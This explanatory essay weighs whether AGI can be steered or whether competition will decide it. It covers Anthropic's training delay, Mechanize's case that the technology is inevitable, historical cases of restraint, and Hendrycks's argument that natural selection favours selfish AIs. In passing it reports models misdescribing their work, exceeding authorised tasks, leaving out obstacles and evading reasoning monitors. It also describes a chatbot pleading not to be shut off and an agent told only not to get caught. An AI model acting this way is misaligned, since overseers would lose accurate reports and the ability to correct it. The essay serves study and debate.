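# Can humans steer artificial general intelligence, or will competition decide how it develops?

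## What it means to steer AGI or leave it to competition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build increasingly capable AI systems, and several of these companies aim to build AGI. Steering AGI means deliberately influencing how soon it arrives, what kind of system it is, or how it behaves. Some writers think people can do this. Others expect competition among companies, states and eventually the AI systems themselves to determine these outcomes regardless of what anyone intends, and a few of these writers would welcome that.

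A decision by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the disagreement. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company's security and alignment (getting a system to keep to the aims and limits its makers intend) fell short of the standard it now wanted for its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. In it, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in a race where, by his account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

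Critics think the delay is too small or impossible to check. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he suspects his model understates the effect a little. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. Its author still believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic's share prospectus also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

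In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued against one company stopping alone. Suppose the chance that things go well is about 80 per cent if the careful company builds the technology quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else in the race does. A company that drops out alone then lowers the chance from 80 to 60 per cent. If rivals might follow, and a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95 per cent, stopping first is the better choice once the probability that they follow passes about 57 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is partly about what rivals would do and partly about how much danger a slowdown removes.

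### What counts as AGI, and what there is to steer

AGI has no universally accepted definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the systems, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI. The most common definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adopts roughly this meaning but notes that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

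*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them with a machine. One response is to replace the single threshold with levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five levels of generality, and only systems at the top level cover the full range of human cognitive tasks.

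The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a bigger problem for forecasting than for steering. A government can limit the speed of AI research without first deciding which models count as AGI. But a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 whatever governments do may be right under one definition and wrong under another.

Steering AGI means influencing how soon developers build it, what kind of system they build, and how it behaves. The system could be a tool that does a bounded job on request, an agent that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, or a successor that takes over the running of things from people. Its behaviour includes the goals it pursues and the limits it stays within.

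Someone can be hopeful about one target and doubtful about another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt but thinks a slowdown is achievable. He is most confident about behaviour. He says the risks depend on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that good choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland instead puts his hopes in an international slowdown, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people.

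*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that researchers should change the kind of AI they aim for, dropping generality as the goal and building systems that specialise. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, on LessWrong, gives a reason to think that this choice is already narrow. Training takes a great deal of computing power and each model builds on earlier ones, so developers will probably only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible designs, and the first superintelligence will most likely be a recognisable descendant of an existing model family such as Claude. A reader who accepts this could give up on steering what kind of AI gets built and still work on how it behaves, with better prospects because there would be fewer families to get right.

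### Selection, breeding and conflict

The idea that machines evolve is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent The Press a half-satirical letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and said the watch had evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He asked who would follow humanity as the dominant species, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

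Butler had in mind selection, a process in which some variants leave more copies than others, so their inherited traits spread. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: members of a population differ (variation), copies resemble their originals (inheritance), and some variants leave more copies because of how they differ (unequal copying). *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these conditions the bare minimum and warns that some cases meet them only marginally. Among computer viruses, for example, the most infectious survive, but the viruses often do not mutate.

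AI models can meet all three. Developers train different versions of a model. A new version often starts from an old one's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training recipe, and models related this way form a lineage. Companies run many copies of some versions and retire others.

Selection can occur without conflict, in which one party gains by another's loss. Suppose two assistants each have 100 running copies, and in every period the copies of the first triple while those of the second double. After five periods there are 24,300 copies of the first and 3,200 of the second. The first has grown from half the population to 88 per cent of it, although the second has lost no copies. One must shrink for the other to grow only when something they need, such as chips, is scarce. Conflict can also occur without selection, as when two companies fight a lawsuit and nothing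 about either is copied. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy preprint, calls natural selection "ruthlessly competitive" and says that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. This claim about which traits tend to spread needs evidence about the environment in which the copying happens.

Breeding meets the same three conditions as natural selection but differs in what determines which animals reproduce. A dog breeder chooses which dogs have puppies by his own standard, while wolves leave cubs if they survive and mate. In the breeder scenario for AI, humans decide which systems get copied and by what standard. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread or vanish by their own success in an open environment, without a human choosing.

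Butler described machines as bred by people. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" did for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals, and that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands". A few lines later he was less sure, and thought machines might in time develop reproductive organs, because people had an interest in giving them some and machinery already helped to make machinery. Amodei worries about a modern version of this, in which AI models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. He says that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

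### Where people choose, and where rivalry presses

Developers start training current models with pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the model's weights until it predicts human text well. People choose the text, the model's size and the start date, which Anthropic says it moved. They don't individually choose the habits the model learns from the text.

The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. People write the scoring rules, but they may write them badly. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains that if the score doesn't measure what the researchers want, a model can do well on the test without behaving as they expected.

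Last, the company decides which version to release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (Lü, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two tests on which it had done worse than before. It did not always state accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised. This is breeding in a fairly strict sense, since people examined a variant and chose not to distribute copies to the public. OpenAI also has checks before the release stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well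 as for release.

Competition puts the most pressure on release dates. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it said was faster than its predecessor at the same price. Seven weeks later OpenAI was selling a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that it appeared just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing does not prove that competition hurried anyone, but the new model did not clearly behave better than GPT-6, which was already on the market. According to OpenAI's own safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning.

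Competition happens at several levels, and what it takes to win differs from one to the next.

| Level | What competes | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Variants of a model, and habits within it | Scoring rules and developers' judgement |
| Market | Products | Customers' choices, price |
| Companies | Laboratories seeking money, staff and chips | Investors, recruits, revenue |
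| States | Governments seeking economic and military power | Relative strength, treaties where they hold |
| AI agents | Running systems seeking computing power or copies | Their own success, unless people control the copying |

The levels can conflict. Greater persistence is a selling point, but in GPT-6.1 it came with behaviour that failed OpenAI's tests. Competition for staff can favour caution. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". This is his account of his own company, and he grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

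Not every level involves selection, either. States compete fiercely but seldom leave copies of themselves. It is an open question whether selection acts on AI agents. A commenter on *Non-competitive superintelligence*, an essay by Davey Morse, asks whether agents reproduce in the relevant way, since in biology species evolve and individual organisms do not. An agent that copied its own weights would pass on its traits almost perfectly, but the copies would not vary until something altered them.

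### Whether competition will decide, and whether it should

In a LessWrong post collected in *All of Davey Morse's Comments + Replies*, Davey Morse, who founded an AI social network, divides the forum's writing on alignment in two. His impression is that about half of it assumes human design will determine how AGI develops, while the rest assumes the surviving AGIs will be the ones that evolve to survive. A commenter asked why it could not be both. If people do the right things, the commenter argued, the outcome is up to them. If they don't, which the commenter thought likely, evolution takes over, and the result is "still largely up to us at first, but increasingly less up to us".

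Morse mostly agreed, but thought it completely unrealistic to expect people to do the right things, such as halting all AGI competition within and between countries. In another thread, he argued that developers can hope for a mild kind of agent while they are united and control which agents exist. Once they compete with each other and the agents gain the power to modify themselves, he wrote, "we have to defer to evolutionary logic". The person he was debating found that logic less alarming, arguing that agents that merely maintain the conditions for their own survival may well outcompete agents that are also burdened with a limitless goal.

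That exchange is about what will happen. Whether competition should decide is a separate question, though people often answer the two together. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a prediction about rivals and governments, which a pause that held would refute. "Undesirable" is a judgement, which he bases on the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, the great benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be developed safely. Someone could think a pause would work and still oppose it, or want one and think it impossible. But the two claims are connected, because if China would pause too, there would be much less reason to worry about authoritarian states building AI first.

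Butler did not approve of the future he predicted. He wrote that no truly philosophic mind could doubt that machines would one day rule the world, and he expected them to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun.

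## The view that incentives decide which technologies get built

Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and incentives, not choices, determine which technologies get built. Applied to AGI, it suggests that steering will fail even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning, because if one group declines to build AGI, another will decide the gain is too large to give up.

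*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea's history in computing to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge claimed to be more certain that superhuman machines would transform humanity than of how anyone would build them. Ten years later he added that people would do anything to be the first to gain such an advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the steady improvement of computer chips into a law covering the whole history of the universe. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI described a future that was both great and "unstoppable".

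*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) bases its case on incentives, whereas Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman relied on curves of accelerating progress. The paper compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. The paper argues that, "to a first approximation", the future of civilisation is already fixed.

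The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy and sells AI laboratories simulated work tasks for training their models. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". The company therefore benefits if engineers accept the essay's prediction and stop looking for alternatives. This is a good reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

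### From the telephone to full automation

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learnt to grind lenses. Few would dispute this, but it only limits what can come next and doesn't pick out one thing from all that is possible. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, observes that tools for defending computers need not wait for tools for attacking them. (Drago also has a product to sell. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person.)

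Barnett and colleagues point to inventors who independently made the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

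These cases show that no single inventor was indispensable, since the world would have had telephones without Bell. They show much less about whether a society can hold a technology back, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone or cheap aluminium. They also leave room for the timing to vary. Whittle patented his engine in 1930 and let the patent lapse five years later, when the Air Ministry would not pay to renew it. Drago makes a similar point about AI. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit backed by donors who expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. That figure is a guess, but if he is even partly right, the date has depended on people's decisions.

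Societies with no contact also ended up with similar technologies, which is further evidence for this view. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like structure, and conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

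The Aztecs are an awkward example, because they knew of the wheel and put it on children's toys but never on a cart. The Incas carried loads on llamas and had no carts either. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that a handcart doesn't need one. Ilija Lichkovski, in a reply on LessWrong, says the essay picks out the similarities and plays down the differences that mattered. Spain had an empire that crossed oceans, and the two societies differed greatly in their capacity for organised violence.

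A society can leave an efficient tool unused for centuries. But the Aztec empire fell within three years of Cortés's landing, and a determinist can argue that isolation had only delayed competition with societies that used such tools.

The most important part of the argument for AGI concerns technologies that have a large advantage and no substitute. Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job for a similar price. They think efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think AI is such a technology because a machine can in principle do any task, and a country that declined to use AI would fall far behind.

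They expect the same logic to favour AI that replaces workers over AI that helps them. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room to use it, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think tools that help workers will do well at first, but only because early AI is limited.

What machines can do in principle differs from what companies will build. Fisher and Severini, who finished their paper before the Mechanize essay appeared, describe three possible futures, in which innovations come faster than, as fast as, or slower than the bottlenecks that hold them up. Progress keeps accelerating only in the first. They cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. AI may well reverse that trend, but anyone who says full automation is certain has to show that it will.

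Drago also objects that the essay's claim narrows from technologies in general to only those with a decisive advantage. He calls it unfalsifiable, because any technology people held back can be judged afterwards not to have been decisive. The objection has force, but the claim can still be tested by asking how large a technology's advantage looked at the time and then checking what people did.

### How competition could force the outcome

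In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, described how incentives might constrain whole societies through a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. A society that declines a technology with a large military or economic advantage loses ground to societies that adopt it. It may copy them, fall under their influence or be conquered. Over time, more of the world adopts the technology, even if many people in each society would have preferred to do without it.

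How far incentives decide which technologies get built depends on the scale considered and the strength of competition. Dafoe thinks determinist accounts and accounts based on human choice can both be right at different scales. Competition leaves few options over centuries and across many societies, but people's interests and beliefs matter much more over a few years inside one ministry or company. Incentives also decide less when competition is weak. Tokugawa Japan kept foreign contact to a minimum for more than two centuries and let its weapons fall far behind Europe's, with few consequences until American warships arrived in 1853.

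How hard it is for a country to decline a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives up. If one of two equally wealthy countries declines a technology and grows at 2 per cent a year, while the other adopts it and grows at 3 per cent, the adopter will be about 10 per cent richer after ten years. A determined country could live with that gap. If adoption raised growth to 30 per cent instead, the adopter would be 27 per cent richer after one year and more than eleven times richer after ten. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer for AGI. Mechanize's founders expect something like 30 per cent, and if they are right, a country would find it very hard to abstain alone for long.

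Jan Kulveit, who studies how AI could gradually take power away from people, thinks the essay leaves out the possibility of societies abstaining together. In a LessWrong post, he grants that humanity is badly coordinated at present, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate action at larger scales. A civilisation that could act deliberately could choose among technologies. He describes the situation as a race between people who build ways to coordinate and people who make human labour worthless. Dafoe's mechanism doesn't rule out such coordination, because it describes what happens to societies that compete, and a treaty that held would change the terms of the competition.

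Lichkovski objects on different grounds, arguing that a few people at a few moments have outsized effects on history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. A different officer might have started a nuclear war. The example shows that the same technology can leave the world in very different states, which matters a great deal if AGI is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about whether people can stop a technology from being built, since both sides had built nuclear weapons decades earlier.

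### Cases in which people held a technology back

If Mechanize is right, every technology that people have held back for long should have had a good substitute or offered little.

| Technology | What people held back, and for how long | Means | Advantage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New reactors in the United States, with no approvals between 1978 and 2012 | Safety rules, high costs, public opposition | Moderate: coal and gas did the job, with more pollution |
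| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more states, since 1970 | Treaty, inspections, alliances, threats | Very large |
| Biological weapons | American offensive work since 1969, and most other states' since 1975 | Renunciation, then a treaty without inspections | Disputed, and small for states with nuclear weapons |
| Human cloning | All births, as far as anyone knows, since the first cloned sheep in 1996 | National bans, professional norms | Small for the first few decades |
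| Gene-edited babies | All births but three, in 2018 and 2019 | National bans, professional norms, prison sentences | Small at first |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments for about seven months from July 1974, then tight rules for several years | Scientists' own agreement, then conditions on funding | Large, but delayed more than lost |
| Ozone-depleting CFCs | Nearly all production, since 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Treaty, trade penalties, aid to poorer countries | Moderate, and smaller once substitutes arrived |
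| Strong encryption | Exports from the United States, until 2000 | Export licences, a criminal investigation | Large for business and privacy |

Nuclear power fits Mechanize's claim fairly well. Americans gave up a useful source of energy and burned other fuels. The physics was the same in France, which came to draw about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, so politics clearly decided how far the technology went. But the Americans didn't fall behind the French as a result, which is consistent with the other fuels being good enough substitutes.

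The history of encryption also fits this view. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then the Clipper Chip had failed, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. Encryption was probably one of the hardest technologies to control, because anyone who had the program could copy it for free and foreign programmers could write their own.

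Good substitutes made it easier to phase out CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but companies developed those substitutes partly because they faced the prospect of a ban. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, looked for alternatives, let the work lapse in the early 1980s when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty became more likely. Governments signed that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the following year.

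Drago makes the same argument using renewable energy. For decades nothing matched fossil fuels on price, and governments funded solar and wind power until they could compete. He slightly overstates the result when he says renewables produce close to half of electricity. They make up about half of the world's generating capacity but produce nearer a third of its electricity. The example is still evidence that the available substitutes aren't fixed. But this approach would help with AGI only if someone could make a good enough substitute, and Drago admits he can't guarantee that his candidates, such as powerful systems for narrow fields and tools that assist workers, would be good enough.

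Barnett and colleagues test their own view against nuclear weapons, because nothing else matches them. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes, the last two under American pressure. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000.

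Mechanize's founders are right that nobody prevented the first bomb and that the great powers kept theirs. They could also answer that many countries without the bomb shelter under an American promise of protection, which works as a substitute. That explanation fits South Korea and Japan reasonably well, but not South Africa, which had no such promise, or Sweden, which was neutral at the time. The promise was itself a policy, which American governments offered partly to stop their allies from building bombs. The difficulty of making weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and of doing so in secret, also helped limit the spread of the bomb. Controlling AGI would be more like controlling nuclear weapons if building it continues to need enormous data centres, and more like controlling encryption if it doesn't.

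An international ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, but it had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

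The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while its main rival had them, and it suffered no identifiable disadvantage. This was probably because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and its generals doubted that germs would be of much use in battle. Since the Americans had a substitute, the case is a poor counterexample to the claim about substitutes. A determinist will also point out that the rival cheated as soon as nobody could check, which is a strong warning about treaties without inspections.

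Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that clones would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. A commenter on LessWrong replied that copies of the greatest mathematicians might be an immense advantage, though that advantage would have to wait until the clones grew up.

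In gene editing, such a norm held even after one scientist broke it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and nobody has announced another such birth since. He did not start a race, partly because following him offered no quick reward.

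Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is the closest example on the list to a deliberate slowdown. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. Scientists observed the pause until February 1975, when they met in Asilomar, California, and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. American funding rules followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as the worst fears faded. By 1978 researchers had bacteria making human insulin. Scientists had postponed a technology of great commercial value without a treaty, and they were still able to develop it later. But the field was small, and most of its researchers depended on public grants.

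The cases support a weaker claim than Mechanize's. In none of them did everyone permanently give up a technology that offered a quick and overwhelming advantage. Nuclear weapons come closest, since people limited their spread for half a century but never eliminated them. That effort achieved a good deal, though less than the abolition some would want for AGI.

### What a list of cases can show

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected such cases more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers want to know when ethical concerns or risks to strangers can outweigh a large incentive.

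The biggest example in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spreading particles that reflect sunlight. The paper estimates its value at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. In 2020 no country tested a covid vaccine this way, though doing so might have sped up approval. No treaty forbade it, but regulators and ethics boards in different countries separately reached much the same answer, which suggests that shared professional standards can hold back something valuable without anyone negotiating.

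This list can't show how often restraint works, because the researchers set out to find cases of it. Estimating that would mean listing all the technologies that once looked tempting and counting how many were built. Nobody has such a list, and it would be hard to draw up. Mechanize's examples are also selective, but they favor cases where control failed. Barnett and colleagues cite the printing press, which Catholic monarchs tried to control through censorship, and the machinery that Britain failed to keep from its rivals in the early nineteenth century. They don't mention that China kept the secret of making silk from the West for centuries, although silk was very valuable.

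The value of a technology nobody built is always an estimate, and the estimate of trillions for geoengineering could be far off. Many of the cases are also unresolved. Nobody has cloned a person as of 2026, but someone might by 2100.

AI Impacts' definition also leaves out restraint from self-interest, since it counts only harms to others. If the people building AGI come to believe that it could kill them too, they have a motive to stop that none of the project's cases could include. But a commenter under *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power, because AI pays off much faster. A company can train and deploy a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Mechanize also emphasizes quick rewards.

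### Belief in inevitability as a cause

Unlike a forecast of the tides, a forecast that AGI is inevitable can affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states that believe AGI is certain feel great pressure to get it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Admitting how uncertain the forecast is gives governments and companies room to act.

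How much belief in inevitability matters depends on why the competitors are competing. It matters a lot to a government that would rather not build AGI and does so only because it expects a rival to, but a company that wants the profits would carry on either way. In the illustrative numbers from the previous section, stopping first became the better choice once the chance that rivals would follow passed about 57 per cent. An essay that persuaded everyone that rivals never follow would push their estimates below that threshold, and the race would go on even if rivals would in fact have followed.

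Drago compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. He says people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. This is not quite fair, because the founders claim that the outcome is fixed but that people can choose how soon it comes. They can consistently work to bring it about sooner, but they then need a separate argument that sooner is better.

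They argue briefly that full automation will bring abundance and cures that could extend billions of lives, so people will die if it is delayed. Drago quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a two in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years. Barnett thinks people could still live well on dividends, welfare and charity. In the discussion under Kulveit's post, he added that he would object to AIs taking power by force but much less to people handing it over through law and trade. Whether these claims are right doesn't affect whether AGI is inevitable, and someone could accept the whole argument about incentives but still want to go as slowly as possible.

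Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, roughly agrees with this view in *Water Above the Ocean*, and thinks the way a society produces its wealth largely shapes how it treats its people. Governments that fund themselves from oil tend to neglect their citizens, and governments that could fund themselves from AI might do the same. Because of this risk, Keller is more worried than the Mechanize founders, who start from much the same premises.

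### What the argument leaves to pacing

Barnett and colleagues think humans cannot give up a transformative technology entirely, but they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Their comparison of technological development to a stream also allows for delay, since barriers can hold the water back for a while.

Most people who want to slow AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up are asking to delay AGI, not to prevent it. They need enough time to learn how to control it, and rules for how people build and use it. Even if every step of Mechanize's argument is sound, it doesn't show that this is impossible. It does weaken the case for a permanent ban.

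The founders treat delay as hardly worth discussing, which assumes a lot. They say one generation without human clones tells us little, but a one-generation delay to AGI would last 25 or 30 years. That is far longer than the six weeks Anthropic has announced and longer than many advocates of a pause would dare to ask for.

A delay is worthwhile only if it changes something, and Keller uses the end of the British Empire to argue that it can. The colonies were going to become independent eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India drove millions from their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Keller also points out that not all the world's water has run down to the sea, since some has stayed frozen in glaciers for a million years. But Keller acknowledges that slowing down also does harm, because children die for want of a cure and people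 are killed on the roads while unions fight self-driving cars. For that reason, Keller does not want America to stop on its own.

The pressure that makes a technology hard to give up also makes it hard to delay when rivals don't. In the example of the two countries, the rival grew at 30 per cent while the other waited, and after a single year it was 27 per cent richer than the country that waited. If both wait, they go without the growth but neither falls behind, so a joint delay is much easier to sustain than a lone one, as long as each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. The Americans could not tell this with Soviet biological weapons.

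## The view that natural selection will shape AI systems

A society that declines a powerful technology may lose ground to societies that adopt it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects a similar process among AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to decide which systems survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He therefore concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

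The argument doesn't depend on how anyone builds AGI. Hendrycks compares it to how people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity. It also doesn't depend on a single rogue system. Even if some developers build systems that look after people, others will build less scrupulous ones, and he expects those to win.

### Whether selection will dominate

AI systems can easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal copying). Hendrycks adds that inheritance doesn't require anyone to copy a model's weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch still reuses old data and designs, and competitors imitate successful products. For example, Microsoft's Edge browser runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, which had overtaken Microsoft's own Internet Explorer.

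He illustrates the first premise with a story in which companies give AI agents goals and constraints. One company forbids its agent to break the law, while another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options and does better when those options help, so its owner gains an advantage over the first company. Meanwhile, managers stop checking an agent's work after months without finding a mistake, because checking costs money. After enough such decisions, agents run bank accounts and hire staff with very little oversight.

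Besides the invented story, Hendrycks gives some historical examples. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learnt by playing against itself, and was far harder to inspect. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. This is good evidence that competition rewards performance over transparency, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because a system nobody can inspect may still do as people ask, and companies sometimes reject a model for how it behaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

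Hendrycks argues that competition often determines which AI systems people copy. He is answering the objection that the process is breeding, since people do the choosing. Suppose a government at war sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its autonomous weapons if it gives them more freedom, but expects certain defeat if only the enemy does so. It may well take the risk. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and thinks nearly all industrial AI development can already count as natural selection.

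This makes the first premise easier to accept but less alarming. A company that drops a dishonest model because customers complain is also responding to competition. That counts as natural selection in Hendrycks's sense, and it favours honesty. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, about which traits competition rewards.

### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it helps the information of others to spread. Selfish behaviour in this sense does not require malice. Lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so the killers leave more offspring. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both.

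Because the definition is about information, the same act can be both altruistic and selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but her act is selfish at the level of genes because it protects relatives who share many of hers. By the same reasoning, Hendrycks usually counts AI systems as selfish if they help one another but not people.

His examples of selfish behaviour in AI include a chatbot that pleads with its user not to switch it off, an app that makes it harder for users to cut back, and a program that does a job so cheaply that people lose theirs. None of these behaviours requires intent.

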